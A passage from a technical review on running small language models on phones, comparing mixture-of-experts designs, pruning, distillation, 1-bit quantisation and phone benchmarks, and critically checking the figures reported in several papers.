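They could repair this with little training by copying the expert closest to the new domain and training only the copy, for an hour on eight graphics processors. Adding one expert for each of the eight new domains cut the smallest model's perplexity on those domains from 21.4 to 16.0 without making the model worse on the old ones. This is domain adaptation, though, which requires knowing the new domain in advance.

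### Falling back on a general expert

A phone app cannot have an expert for every subject, so an obvious step is to add a general expert for everything else. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model this way in *FlexOlmo*, mainly so that organisations could contribute to it without sharing their data. They trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. Each data owner then copies that model's feed-forward networks and trains the copies on private data, while the general expert and the attention weights stay fixed.

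Each expert has its own row in the router, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of that owner's documents. During training, an expert only ever competes with the general one, so Shi and colleagues added a handicap for when all of them compete together. The layer prefers expert i to the general expert only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_general · x

where r is an expert's row in the router and bᵢ is a negative number. If the maths expert scores 2.1, the general expert 2.0 and the handicap is −0.3, the general expert wins. A token that only slightly resembles one of the special domains therefore goes to the general expert.

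The full model has eight experts, with four active per token. The table compares it with the general model and three single-domain models, each of which continued training on 50 billion tokens from one domain:

| Model | Nine multiple-choice tests | MMLU (school and university subjects) | Maths | Writing news | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 68.7 | 55.9 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
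| Maths only | 62.5 | 50.6 | 53.1 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| News only | 46.5 | 36.4 | 2.5 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| Academic papers only | 41.0 | 33.8 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.5 |
| FlexOlmo | 70.8 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

After training on one domain, the news model gained 1.7 points on writing news but lost almost 20 on MMLU, so even 7 billion parameters did not prevent heavy losses. FlexOlmo avoided those losses and beat the general model on every group of tests.

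Removing the handicap from a smaller version with four experts lowered the average only from 46.7 to 45.8. The average fell to 38.8 when the owners trained their experts without the fixed general expert alongside. Learning to work with a general expert therefore seems to matter most.

FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active, far too many for a phone. Its extra training data also matched several of the tests, such as maths and code. The gains of 2.1 and 4.5 points on general tests (the first two columns) are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar subjects. But they come from a model with five times the total parameters and 40% more training text, so they can't be attributed to the routing alone.

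### Experts that form without domain labels

Wang and colleagues avoid fixed domain labels, which are ambiguous and make it hard to apply a model to new domains. They train a mixture in which the domains emerge from the data, guided only by the fact that tokens in the same document usually share a subject. For each document and layer, the model averages the router's weights over all the tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. Each token's active experts must then come from that pool.

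If the pool size d equals the number of active experts, all tokens in a document use the same experts. If d covers all the experts, the model is an ordinary mixture. Wang and colleagues draw d at random for each document so that the finished model works with pools of any size. The load-balancing penalty initially interfered with this by pushing tokens in the same document towards different experts. Calculating the penalty over many more documents at once solved the problem.

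The EMO model has 128 experts per layer, eight of them active, which gives it about 1 billion active parameters out of 14 billion in total. It was trained on the same trillion tokens as a standard mixture of experts. The full models performed about equally well. EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU and the standard mixture scored 42.4, though EMO was 1.9 points behind on school maths problems.

Keeping only the quarter of experts most useful for one subject and deleting the others lowered EMO's score by about 1 point and the standard mixture's by about 10. Keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3 and 15 points. The experts had specialised by subject, in groups such as health, US politics and film reviews.

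For the developer, this looks like a way to fit a large model on a phone. If the parameter counts are taken at face value, a quarter of the experts plus the rest of the network come to about 3.6 billion parameters, which take up 1.8 GB at 4 bits, compared with 7 GB for the full model. A handful of pharmacy questions would be enough to choose the experts, since Wang and colleagues found that five examples sufficed.

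But a pharmacy subset may be worse at tenancy law than a dense model of the same size. The 1-point loss applies to subsets tested on the subject they were selected for. When the researchers picked experts at random, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing as the subset shrank. A pharmacy subset is not random and would probably keep some general ability, but deleting the experts for other subjects seems likely to widen the generalisation gap. The developer could test this by choosing a subset for one MMLU subject and scoring it on the others.

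### Mixtures and dense models of the same size

Huber, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *CoSMoEs*, a study from Meta, compared mixtures with dense models that had about the same number of active parameters, and with others that had about the same total. They pretrained every model from scratch on the same educational web text for the same number of steps. The mixtures had eight experts per layer, with two active. The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks, on which guessing scores 32.9:

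| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone size: dense | 1.50 billion | 1.50 billion | 48.8 |
| Phone size: mixture | 1.37 billion | 3.75 billion | 51.1 |
| Phone size: mixture with compressed experts | 1.42 billion | 3.65 billion | 52.2 |
| Phone size: dense | 3.61 billion | 3.61 billion | 52.8 |
| Wearable size: dense | 189 million | 189 million | 39.9 |
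| Wearable size: mixture | 188 million | 377 million | 43.2 |
| Wearable size: mixture with compressed experts | 188 million | 377 million | 43.2 |
| Wearable size: dense | 380 million | 380 million | 42.9 |

At phone size, the standard mixture closed a little over half of the gap between the small and large dense models. At wearable size, it matched the larger dense model. The compressed experts replace each weight matrix with the product of two narrower ones and use the saved parameters to add layers.

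At phone size, the standard mixture has 24 layers and the small dense model only 16, so part of the mixture's lead may come from being deeper. At wearable size, both have 19 layers, and the mixture still leads by 3.3 points.

These standard benchmarks do not test generalisation across domains. The models learned from general educational pages rather than a specific domain, and answered questions on science, common sense and reading. On two of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU, every model scored close to chance. The results show that a mixture of experts makes better use of a given amount of computation per token, but they do not show whether its performance drops less on unfamiliar text.

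A mixture of experts that has as many parameters as a dense model but uses less computation per token also takes less computation per token to train. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tested whether a mixture could outperform a dense model with the same total parameters, training computation and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, varying the share of parameters active per token.

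At both sizes, mixtures did best with about 20% of their parameters active. The measure was bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. At 2 billion parameters, the best mixture needed 0.0064 fewer bits per character than a dense model trained with the same computation. A dense model trained with nearly twice the computation needed 0.0049 fewer than the mixture, so the mixture gave slightly more than half the benefit of that extra training.

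The validation text had a different distribution from the training text, so the comparison gives some evidence about generalisation. But it uses only each model's score on that text, so it can't show whether a mixture's score drops less between familiar and unfamiliar text.

Equal computation also meant that the best 2-billion mixture trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model. To equalise the data, Li, Xuyang and colleagues trained the mixtures on a smaller set of text several times over. The mixtures kept their lead in bits per character. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture beat the dense model on 12 of 16 benchmarks when all its text was fresh, but with repeated text it won only four and tied one. Its MMLU score also dropped from 32.9 to 24.6, about the level of guessing. The dense model in this comparison had nearly twice the training computation, which put the mixture at a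 disadvantage, but repeating text clearly hurt the recall of facts.

Very small mixtures may need more training data to beat dense models. In more than 2,000 training runs, Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that mixtures with at least 50 million active parameters generally beat dense models with the same number. Mixtures with 10 million active parameters consistently failed to do so unless they had 20 times as much training data, and those with 20 million needed 5 times as much. At every size, adding inactive experts improved the results, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as each token used.

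Studies differ on whether an always-active general expert helps. Li, Xuyang and colleagues got their best results with one, while Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that it made no difference or did harm. Both groups measured overall performance, so a general expert might still be useful as a fallback for unfamiliar text, as FlexOlmo's seems to be.

### Swapping experts in and out of memory

A phone can save memory by loading only the experts that the current token needs and leaving the rest in slower storage. When the next token needs different experts, the phone has to swap them, which takes time. Huber and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discourages such changes:

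loss term = share of expert slots that change × shift in the router's weights

Both parts compare each token with the next. If one token uses experts 1 and 2 and the next uses 1 and 5, the share of changed slots is 50%. Training needs the shift in the router's weights because it changes smoothly and provides a gradient, while the share changes in jumps.

The term cut the share of experts replaced from 43.8% to 6.6%. The table shows what this did to speed at phone size, on a server's graphics processor:

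| Model | Peak memory | Tokens per second | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.5 billion | 5.8 GB | 73.1 | 48.8 |
| Mixture, all experts loaded | 14.7 GB | 40.6 | 51.1 |
| Mixture, swapping experts | 5.4 GB | 15.0 | 51.1 |
| Mixture, swapping, with the loss term | 5.4 GB | 23.1 | 50.7 |
| Dense, 3.6 billion | 14.0 GB | 42.6 | 52.8 |

The loss term made the swapping mixture about 1.5 times as fast and lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points. At wearable size, the drop was 1.9 points. Even the faster mixture ran at less than a third of the speed of the small dense model, which needed about the same memory and scored 1.9 points lower.

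The memory figures correspond to roughly 32 bits per weight. At 4 bits, all of the mixture's weights would take about 1.9 GB, and a phone with that much free memory would not need to swap. On an ordinary processor with everything loaded, the mixture was almost as fast as the small dense model (4.3 tokens per second against 4.5) and more than twice as fast as the large one (1.8). A mixture is most attractive on a device when all its weights fit in memory.

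### Experts in search models

Search models provide an actual out-of-domain test. Sokli, Kasela and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Approaches in Dense Retrieval Tasks*, added one block of six experts after the last layer of a dual encoder, where it adjusts the vectors for queries and documents. They fine-tuned four encoders on MS MARCO, with and without the block, and tested them on 13 BEIR collections without further training. The averages below are calculated from their nDCG@10 scores, for the version that uses one expert per text:

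| Encoder | Parameters | Without experts | With experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 14.5 million | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| BERT-Small | 29 million | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Contriever | 110 million | 0.422 | 0.396 |

Sokli and colleagues conclude that the experts help lightweight encoders generalise, and report improvements on 10 of the 13 collections for TinyBERT and 9 for BERT-Small. On average, however, TinyBERT gained only slightly, with a little more when it combined all six experts (0.285), and BERT-Small gained nothing. Contriever got clearly worse, mainly because its score on COVID-19 documents fell from 0.427 to 0.266.

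Replacing TinyBERT with BERT-Base, without any experts, raised the average by 0.087, over 40 times the gain from adding experts to TinyBERT. Contriever has as many parameters as BERT-Base but scored 0.055 higher because of its different pretraining. For a search model in a phone app, a bigger or better-pretrained encoder looks like a far better use of memory than a block of experts.

### Removing domain-specific weights

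A developer can also try to remove weights that only work in some domains, instead of adding weights for each domain. Yang and colleagues did this with BERT Base in *Doge Tickets*. They noticed that some neurons responded much more strongly to certain product categories than to others, and suspected that these neurons harmed performance on unseen categories.

Their method starts by fine-tuning the model on several domains. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) and each feed-forward network, they then measure how strongly the loss responds to weakening that component, separately in each domain. A strong response means that the component is important there. The score is

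domain-general score = mean importance − λ × variance of importance across domains

where λ sets how heavily uneven components are penalised. Suppose one head has an importance of 0.5 in each of four domains, and another has 1.0 in two domains and 0.1 in the other two. The uneven head has the higher mean, 0.55, but its variance is 0.20, so with λ = 1 its score is only 0.35 and the even head ranks first. Yang and colleagues prune the components with the lowest scores, reset the remaining weights to their values before fine-tuning, and fine-tune again.

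| Model | Average score on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| BERT Base, unpruned | 70.8 |
| Pruned at random | 71.5 |
| Pruned by mean importance | 71.7 |
| Pruned by domain-general score | 72.2 |

Random pruning gave half of the improvement, so finding domain-general weights can account for at most about 0.7 points. Even that may be too high, because the amount of pruning was chosen for its results on the test domains. The gain on the sentence-inference task rose from 0.2 points with five training domains to 0.6 points with three.

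Using a larger model improved accuracy more than pruning did. On one set of Amazon reviews, pruning BERT Base by the domain-general score raised its accuracy on unseen categories from 69.8% to 71.7%. The unpruned BERT Large, with about three times the parameters, scored 73.1%, and pruning raised that to 74.3%. Some domain-specific weights may well be harmful, but these results are weak evidence that a smaller model generalises better because it has fewer of them. Yang and colleagues compared the models only on unseen domains, so it is not clear whether pruning narrowed the gap with seen ones.

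### The Generalized Edge Model

Jha and Paudel, who measured a medical chatbot's large loss outside medicine, propose a Generalized Edge Model to remedy it. The model has 80 million parameters and separate paths for eight domains. A small BERT model estimates the probability that a token belongs to each domain. The token takes the path of its most probable domain if that probability is above 0.7, and a general path otherwise. In their example, "Patient has high temperature today", "temperature" gets 0.85 for healthcare and takes the medical path, while "has" takes the general path.

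This is a reasonable way to handle a missing expert, provided the classifier is unsure about unfamiliar text. If it assigns "deposit" to finance with a probability of 0.9, a question about a deposit held by a landlord will take the wrong path despite the threshold.

Jha and Paudel report a relative gap of 0.10 for the full model and 0.20 without its router, but this is weak evidence that sending tokens to different domains narrows the gap. The router they removed, the Sparse Cross-Attention Router, sorts tokens into 16 clusters and lets each token attend only to others in its cluster. A separate classifier sends tokens to domains, and they report no test without it. Removing a training method meant to preserve general knowledge increased the gap more, to 0.25.

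The gap of 0.10 also doesn't follow from the scores. The model's F1 score was 0.92 on healthcare and 0.89 on general tasks, a relative gap of about 0.03. If 0.89 were the out-of-domain score, a gap of 0.10 would need an in-domain score of 0.99, but the highest reported score is 0.92.

Jha and Paudel say the model beat "GPT-4 Lite" by 7% on general tasks, but this main comparison is impossible to check. They mention the baseline only in the abstract and conclusion, without a reference, a version or a row in any results table.

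The memory total doesn't match the sum of its parts either. They store 40 million parameters at 4 bits, 20 million at 8 bits and 20 million at 6 bits, which take 20, 20 and 15 MB, or 55 MB in total. But they report 1,800 MB and attribute the difference to unspecified "overhead", which would have to be more than 30 times the size of the weights. A developer choosing a model for a small device needs to know which figure is right.

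They also offer a theorem that bears directly on model size:

relative gap ≥ c × compression ratio ÷ √(number of parameters)

where c is a constant and the compression ratio is the original model's size divided by the compressed model's. If this were true, a model with four times the parameters could have half the minimum gap, and heavier compression would always raise that minimum. The proof, however, assumes that compression multiplies the error outside the training domain by the compression ratio and leaves the error inside it unchanged. That compression widens the gap is the very thing it was supposed to prove.

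The algebra doesn't lead to the stated formula even with that assumption. Call the in-domain error e and the compression ratio R, so that the out-of-domain error is R × e. Jha and Paudel put these errors into the formula for the relative gap in place of scores:

(e − R × e) ÷ e = 1 − R

The error e cancels, which removes the only term that depended on the number of parameters. For a model compressed eightfold, the resulting gap is −7. The proof then replaces 1 − R with c × R ÷ √(number of parameters) without connecting the two. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a larger model to have a smaller gap.

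## Memory, latency and compression on small devices

Extra parameters might help a model answer unfamiliar questions, but the model still has to fit on a phone and respond quickly. Compressing a larger model saves memory without removing parameters, but it may reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

### What current phones can run

Artificial Analysis launched its phone benchmark in August 2026. A model qualifies if its weights and the stored results for an 8,000-token conversation together fit in 8 GB. Every model runs at 4 bits per weight or fewer. The score is the average of five tests of using software tools, following precise instructions, recalling facts, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The benchmark also measures how long the phone takes to read a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token reply.

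The table gives results for an iPhone 17 Pro. The weights column follows from the parameter counts in the models' names.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Memory in use | Seconds | Score | Score with one minute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.1 GB | about 0.4 GB | 0.9 | 27 | – |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 1.3 GB | 2.3 GB | 8.0 | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 1.5 GB | 4.0 GB | 21.4 | 63 | 18 |
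| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (mixture of experts) | 4.0 GB | – | 5.7 | 58 | 47 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 4.5 GB | 6.9 GB | over 25 | 61 | 14 |

Qwen3.5 9B has more than three times the parameters of LFM2.5-2.6B, uses three times the memory, takes at least three times as long and scores two points lower. One reason is that it writes very long answers. It produced 74.5 million tokens over the benchmark, compared with 5.2 million for Gemma 4 E4B, which scored within two points of it. The benchmark stops each answer at 16,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5 9B reached that limit 29% of the time. With a limit of 64,000 tokens it scored 64, the same as LFM2.5-2.6B, but a context that long does not fit in a phone's memory.

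A one-minute limit changes the ranking much more. Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens per second, so it can write only about 850 tokens per answer and rarely finishes its reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B ranks first because it uses only about a billion parameters per token. A user waiting for an answer about a deposit would probably care more about this ranking than the main one.

The scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Half of the fact-recall score is for accuracy and half is for not making answers up. On the second half, LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79%, which added 7.9 points to its overall score, and Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 33%, which added 3.3. Without this component, Nanbeige4.2-3B would be ahead of LFM2.5-2.6B. None of the models recalled many facts. The best on the iPhone, Ornith-1.0-9B, answered 15% of the questions correctly.

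Artificial Analysis doesn't train the models on one domain before testing them, so its scores can't measure a generalisation gap. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, ran the timings, though Artificial Analysis validated the method.

The ranking had changed by 30 November 2026, when Rozier's *L'IA sur smartphone* listed LFM3-1.7B first with a score of 69. The model completes the standard reply in 5.5 seconds on the iPhone 17 Pro (53 tokens per second) and in 3.8 seconds on the newer iPhone 18 Pro (80 tokens per second). On the Galaxy S26 Ultra it writes 47 tokens per second. LFM2.5-2.6B has about 50% more parameters but is slower and scores lower. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) attributes the newer model's improvement to a new architecture and training method.

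### Memory on ordinary phones

The iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra each have 12 GB of memory, the top of the usual range. PrismML, which makes heavily compressed models, says in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) that a 12 GB iPhone leaves about 6 GB for a model. This limit is not exact, since Artificial Analysis measured 6.9 GB for two 9-billion-parameter models on such a phone. The difference may come from how the operating system counts memory.

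Estimates of the memory an app can use on an 8 GB phone range from about 2 GB to just under 4 GB. LFM2.5-2.6B, at 2.3 GB, already exceeds the lower estimate. Separate Concerns notes that phones are getting less memory because memory has become expensive, and that the Pixel 11 Pro, for example, has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. Users also have to download the weights, and a large download puts many of them off. A 4 GB file takes about 11 minutes to download at 50 megabits per second.

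On the iPhone 17 Pro, LFM2.5-2.6B used 1.0 GB more memory than its weights alone, while Nanbeige4.2-3B and Qwen3.5 9B each used about 2.5 GB more.

### Models designed for phones

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier generation of these models, with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The designers ran each candidate architecture on a Samsung phone and a laptop, and discarded it if it was too slow or used too much memory. They ranked the rest by speed, memory use and quality on more than 50 internal tests. In an earlier prototype, they had used perplexity as a proxy for quality and cache size as a proxy for efficiency, but neither reliably predicted task scores or speed on a device.

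The search repeatedly chose a design with few attention layers. An attention layer stores numbers for every earlier token in the conversation, and this store, the cache, grows with each token. Most LFM2 layers are short convolutions, which combine each token only with its near neighbours and need no such store. The cache takes

bytes of cache = attention layers × tokens × numbers per token × bytes per number

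LFM2-2.6B has 30 layers, of which 8 use attention, and each of those 8 stores 1,024 numbers per token in the cache. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 67 MB. If all 30 layers used attention, it would take 252 MB.

Liquid AI then timed its models and others on the main processor of a Galaxy S25, at 4 bits per weight. The last column combines the two speeds to estimate the time for a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token reply.

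| Model | Reading, tokens per second | Writing, tokens per second | Estimated seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 1,067 | 194.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 377 | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 147 | 41.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 140 | 39.7 | 13.8 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 143 | 33.8 | 14.7 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B (mixture of experts) | 85 | 48.6 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79 | 24.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57 | 17.2 | 32.8 |

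Gemma 3 1B and Granite 4.0 1B are both labelled 1B, but one takes half as long as the other. LFM2-2.6B takes only slightly longer than Granite 4.0 1B.

The mixture of experts generates text faster than any dense model in the table with at least 2.6 billion parameters, but it processes prompts slowly. Its 1.5 billion active parameters help with generation, which memory bandwidth limits, but prompt processing depends mainly on how fast the phone can calculate, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*. Liquid AI thinks software for running mixtures on phone processors can still improve a lot. On the iPhone 17 Pro, the later LFM2.5 mixture finished in 5.7 seconds and LFM2.5-2.6B in 8.0, so the order can reverse with another phone and model version.

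### Parameter count as a guide to cost

A laptop experiment appears to show an even weaker link between size and speed. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested five small models on finding serious errors in English-to-German translations. They measured each model's memory use and the time it took to judge one sentence on a MacBook Pro. Gemma 3 1B was the fastest, ahead of a model about a third of its size, and Qwen3 1.7B took almost ten times as long.

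The two calculated columns show how much memory the weights alone would need. They use GiB (1.074 billion bytes), which matches the reported figures.

| Model | Milliseconds per sentence | Reported memory | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M | 365 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 905 | 2.22 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 250 | 3.72 | 1.86 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,125 | 2.3 | 2.30 | 4.60 |
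| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,422 | 6.41 | 3.17 | 6.33 |

The reported memory for LFM2 and Llama matches the size of their weights at 16 bits per parameter, while the memory for Gemma and Qwen matches theirs at 32 bits. Gemma's memory use therefore looks 5.6 times as large as LFM2's, but at equal precision it would be about 2.8 times as large. Chopra and colleagues state that they ran every model at 16 bits and processed 16 sentences at once, but the figures leave almost no room for anything besides the weights. Parameter count predicts the memory for weights well if the number of bits per parameter is known.

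Parameter count predicts latency less well than it predicts memory use, but the laptop results probably exaggerate this weakness too. On the Galaxy S25, LFM2-350M processed input and generated text nearly three times as fast as Gemma 3 1B, but on the laptop it was slower than Gemma. The models are the same, so the software that ran them probably caused the difference. Chopra and colleagues also give Gemma's latency as 400 ms in one place and 250 ms in another, and they say all five models fit within 4 GB even though one used 6.41 GB.

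Qwen3 1.7B was more accurate than Gemma after fine-tuning. Its judgements correlated with the right answers at 0.39, 0.42 and 0.88 on the three datasets, against 0.38, 0.28 and 0.77 for Gemma's. Chopra and colleagues trained on all three datasets together, so these scores are all in-domain.

Testing a single model family on phones would show more clearly how model size affects resource use. MLCommons (2026), an industry body that runs standard speed tests, has added Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to its Android app. The app measures both speed and accuracy, using short versions of a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. The 8-billion-parameter model comes from a slightly earlier release than the other two, but comparing these three is still better than comparing models from different companies.

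### The trouble with a single efficiency score

It is tempting to combine accuracy, time and memory in one number. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *How Small Can 6G Reason?*, did this for models that might help to manage mobile networks. They tested each model on 3,722 questions with four possible answers and calculated

edge score = accuracy ÷ (latency × memory)

with latency in milliseconds and memory in GB. They multiply the result by 10,000 for readability. The last column of the table recalculates the score using the memory that the weights need at 16 bits, the precision they used.

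| Model | Accuracy | Latency (ms) | Reported memory (GB) | Edge score | Edge score with memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 22.4% | 50.4 | 0.331 | 134.3 | 164.6 |
| LFM2-350M | 35.8% | 136.3 | 0.137 | 191.7 | 37.1 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 53.0% | 152.5 | 0.266 | 130.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 273.9 | 0.874 | 26.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7% | 338.7 | 1.028 | 20.3 | 1.4 |

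SmolLM2-135M ranks second on edge score even though it answered only 22.4% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Going from guessing to perfect answers can raise the edge score only fourfold, while the lower latency and memory use of a smaller model can raise it by any factor. A program that always answered "A" in 1 ms, using 0.01 GB of memory, would get about 25% right and have an edge score of 250,000.

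Most of the memory figures are also far too low. Qwen2.5 7B has 7.6 billion parameters, which take up about 15 GB at 16 bits, not 1 GB. With realistic memory figures, SmolLM2-135M ranks first by a wide margin.

Ferrag and colleagues timed the models on data-centre processors and warn against reading the scores as estimates for edge devices. They also recommend models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, though their own score ranks other models highest. A developer would do better to set limits on memory and waiting time and then pick the most accurate model within them. That comparison can include accuracy on unfamiliar questions, where the edge score would obscure a 10-point difference.

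### Why compression might cost more on unfamiliar text

The three usual methods of compression give different reasons to expect a loss outside the training domain.

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large teacher. A common loss for each token is

loss = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over the possible next tokens

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "refund", "deposit" and "rent" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the loss is 0.03. It is zero when the two agree. Training adds up this loss only over the texts in the distillation set. If that set contains pharmacy questions and nothing about housing, no part of the loss pushes the student to copy the teacher on tenancy law.

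Researchers usually decide which parts of a model to prune by running it on sample texts, so a part that helps only with subjects missing from the sample looks useless and may be removed. Quantisation instead rounds every weight. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, a 4-bit weight 16 and a 1-bit weight only 2. The simplest forms of quantisation use no sample text, so there is less reason to expect them to favour one subject, but coarse rounding might still destroy knowledge that depends on small differences between weights.

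Few experiments separately measure how compression affects in-domain and out-of-domain performance. In an early one, Du and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT by distillation and by pruning. The compressed models did about as well as the original in-domain but clearly worse out-of-domain, because they relied more on shortcuts in the training data.

Distillation seems to cause little extra loss of performance under ordinary changes of domain. In the GLUE-X results, DistilBERT scored 2.3% lower than its teacher, BERT Base, in-domain and 3.4% lower out-of-domain. Hendrycks and colleagues' results, averaged over both directions of transfer, also showed little or no extra loss for DistilBERT. Du and colleagues' finding may therefore apply mainly to tests in which shortcuts fail.

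Yang and colleagues' *Doge Tickets* reports, by contrast, that pruning parts of BERT Base slightly raised its score on unseen domains, but it gives no scores for the seen ones. All of these models are classifiers from before 2023, and they lost far fewer parameters than a model shrunk from 30 billion to 3 billion.

### Turning a mixture of experts into a dense model

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. It would take up about 15 GB on a phone at 4 bits. They kept 8 experts per layer, joined them into one ordinary feed-forward network and scaled their outputs to make up for the missing router. This produced a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters, or about 1.7 GB at 4 bits. They then trained it to match the original model's predictions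 on educational web pages.

The choice of which experts to keep affected the result most. The obvious method is to keep the experts that the router chooses most often. An alternative is to keep those that get a high weight when chosen. For example, one expert might handle 20% of tokens with an average weight of 0.15, and another 1% of tokens with a weight of 0.40. Counting tokens favours the first expert, a generalist, while the alternative favours the second, a specialist.

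After distillation on 300 million tokens, the models built from frequently used experts averaged about 37% on five general benchmarks, while those built from confidently chosen specialists averaged 40% to 41%. Kim and colleagues' method, which also avoids picking experts that do nearly the same thing, gave the best average, 42% to 43%.

They trained the best version and several alternatives for longer, on about 4 billion tokens.

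| Model | Parameters | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the teacher | 30 billion | 83.2 | 79.7 |
| Dense model from varied specialists | 3.3 billion | 46.1 | 58.1 |
| Dense model from frequently used experts | 3.3 billion | 32.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, pruned and distilled | 3.4 billion | 26.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, as released | 1.7 billion | 62.6 | 66.6 |

The specialist version has a large lead on MMLU, and the humanities contribute most to it. There it scored 49.2%, while the version built from frequently used experts scored 25.4%. This fits Huang and colleagues' theory that a small model first loses knowledge that is rarely useful. The most used experts seem to hold what all texts have in common, so keeping only those discards much of the rest.

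The compressed model still lost 37 points on MMLU, but less than 10 on an easy science test. It also performs worse than Qwen3 1.7B, a conventionally pretrained model with half the parameters, so a developer would currently do better to download the smaller model. The method's advantages are that the mixture already exists and each distillation step took 73 seconds, compared with 116 with a dense teacher.

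When Kim and colleagues chose experts using sample texts from another domain, the final average changed by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, which is mildly reassuring for pruning in general. They did not fine-tune the compressed model on one domain and test it on another, so its generalisation gap is unknown.

### Bonsai 27B

PrismML's Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026, takes quantisation almost as far as it can go. It is a version of Qwen3.6 27B in which every weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. PrismML gives the size as 1.125 bits per weight. That is what results if each scale takes 16 bits and covers 128 weights, since 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125. The formula for weights then gives

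27 billion × 1.125 ÷ 8 = 3.8 billion bytes

which is close to the 3.9 GB that PrismML reports. The original takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. PrismML also sells the idea of a larger variant, with three possible values per weight, which takes up 5.9 GB and is meant for laptops.

The scores below are PrismML's own, from 15 benchmarks on which the models could reason at length before answering. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

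| Category | Qwen3.6 27B | Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | Loss in points | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 91.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 times |
| Coding | 88.7 | 81.9 | 6.8 | 1.6 times |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 73.4 | 9.7 | 1.6 times |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 | 1.6 times |
| Images | 72.6 | 59.6 | 13.0 | 1.5 times |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 1.7 times |
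| Overall | 85.0 | 76.1 | 8.9 | 1.6 times |

PrismML says that mathematics and coding performance is nearly unchanged and that tool use stays within a few points of the original. The tool-use claim is hard to accept for the 1-bit version, which lost 14 points on tool use.

Which ability 1-bit weights damage most depends on the measure. Mathematics lost the fewest points, but the original model already got 95.3% right and had few points to lose. Measured by growth in errors, mathematics suffered the most, though the growth was similar in every category. These figures show little sign that 1-bit weights damage some abilities much more than others. However, the categories are types of task, and they don't test the model outside a domain it was fine-tuned on.

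PrismML also reports an "intelligence density" of 0.53 per GB, which matches the negative base-2 logarithm of the error rate divided by the model's size in GB. Like the edge score, this measure can rise almost without limit as models get smaller. A 0.05 GB model that got 25% of the answers right would have a density of 8.3.

There is little independent evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, the live version of its phone results, lists PrismML among the makers in its score chart for the iPhone 17 Pro, but not in the chart that plots scores against answer times. The page omits timings for models that did not fit on the phone or took too long, but it also displays only 23 of 39 models at once, and PrismML makes smaller models too. The missing entry is a reason to wait for a measured time on a phone, but it does not prove that the 27-billion-parameter model fails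 to run.

Speed could be the larger problem. At a memory bandwidth of 77 GB/s, a model that reads 3.9 GB per token can write at most about 20 tokens per second, or 1,200 per minute. PrismML obtained its scores for Bonsai 27B with long reasoning. When Artificial Analysis limited answers to one minute, Nanbeige4.2-3B's score dropped from 63 to 18, with about 850 tokens per answer. Bonsai 27B's scores could drop similarly, which would remove much of its lead over smaller models that answer directly.

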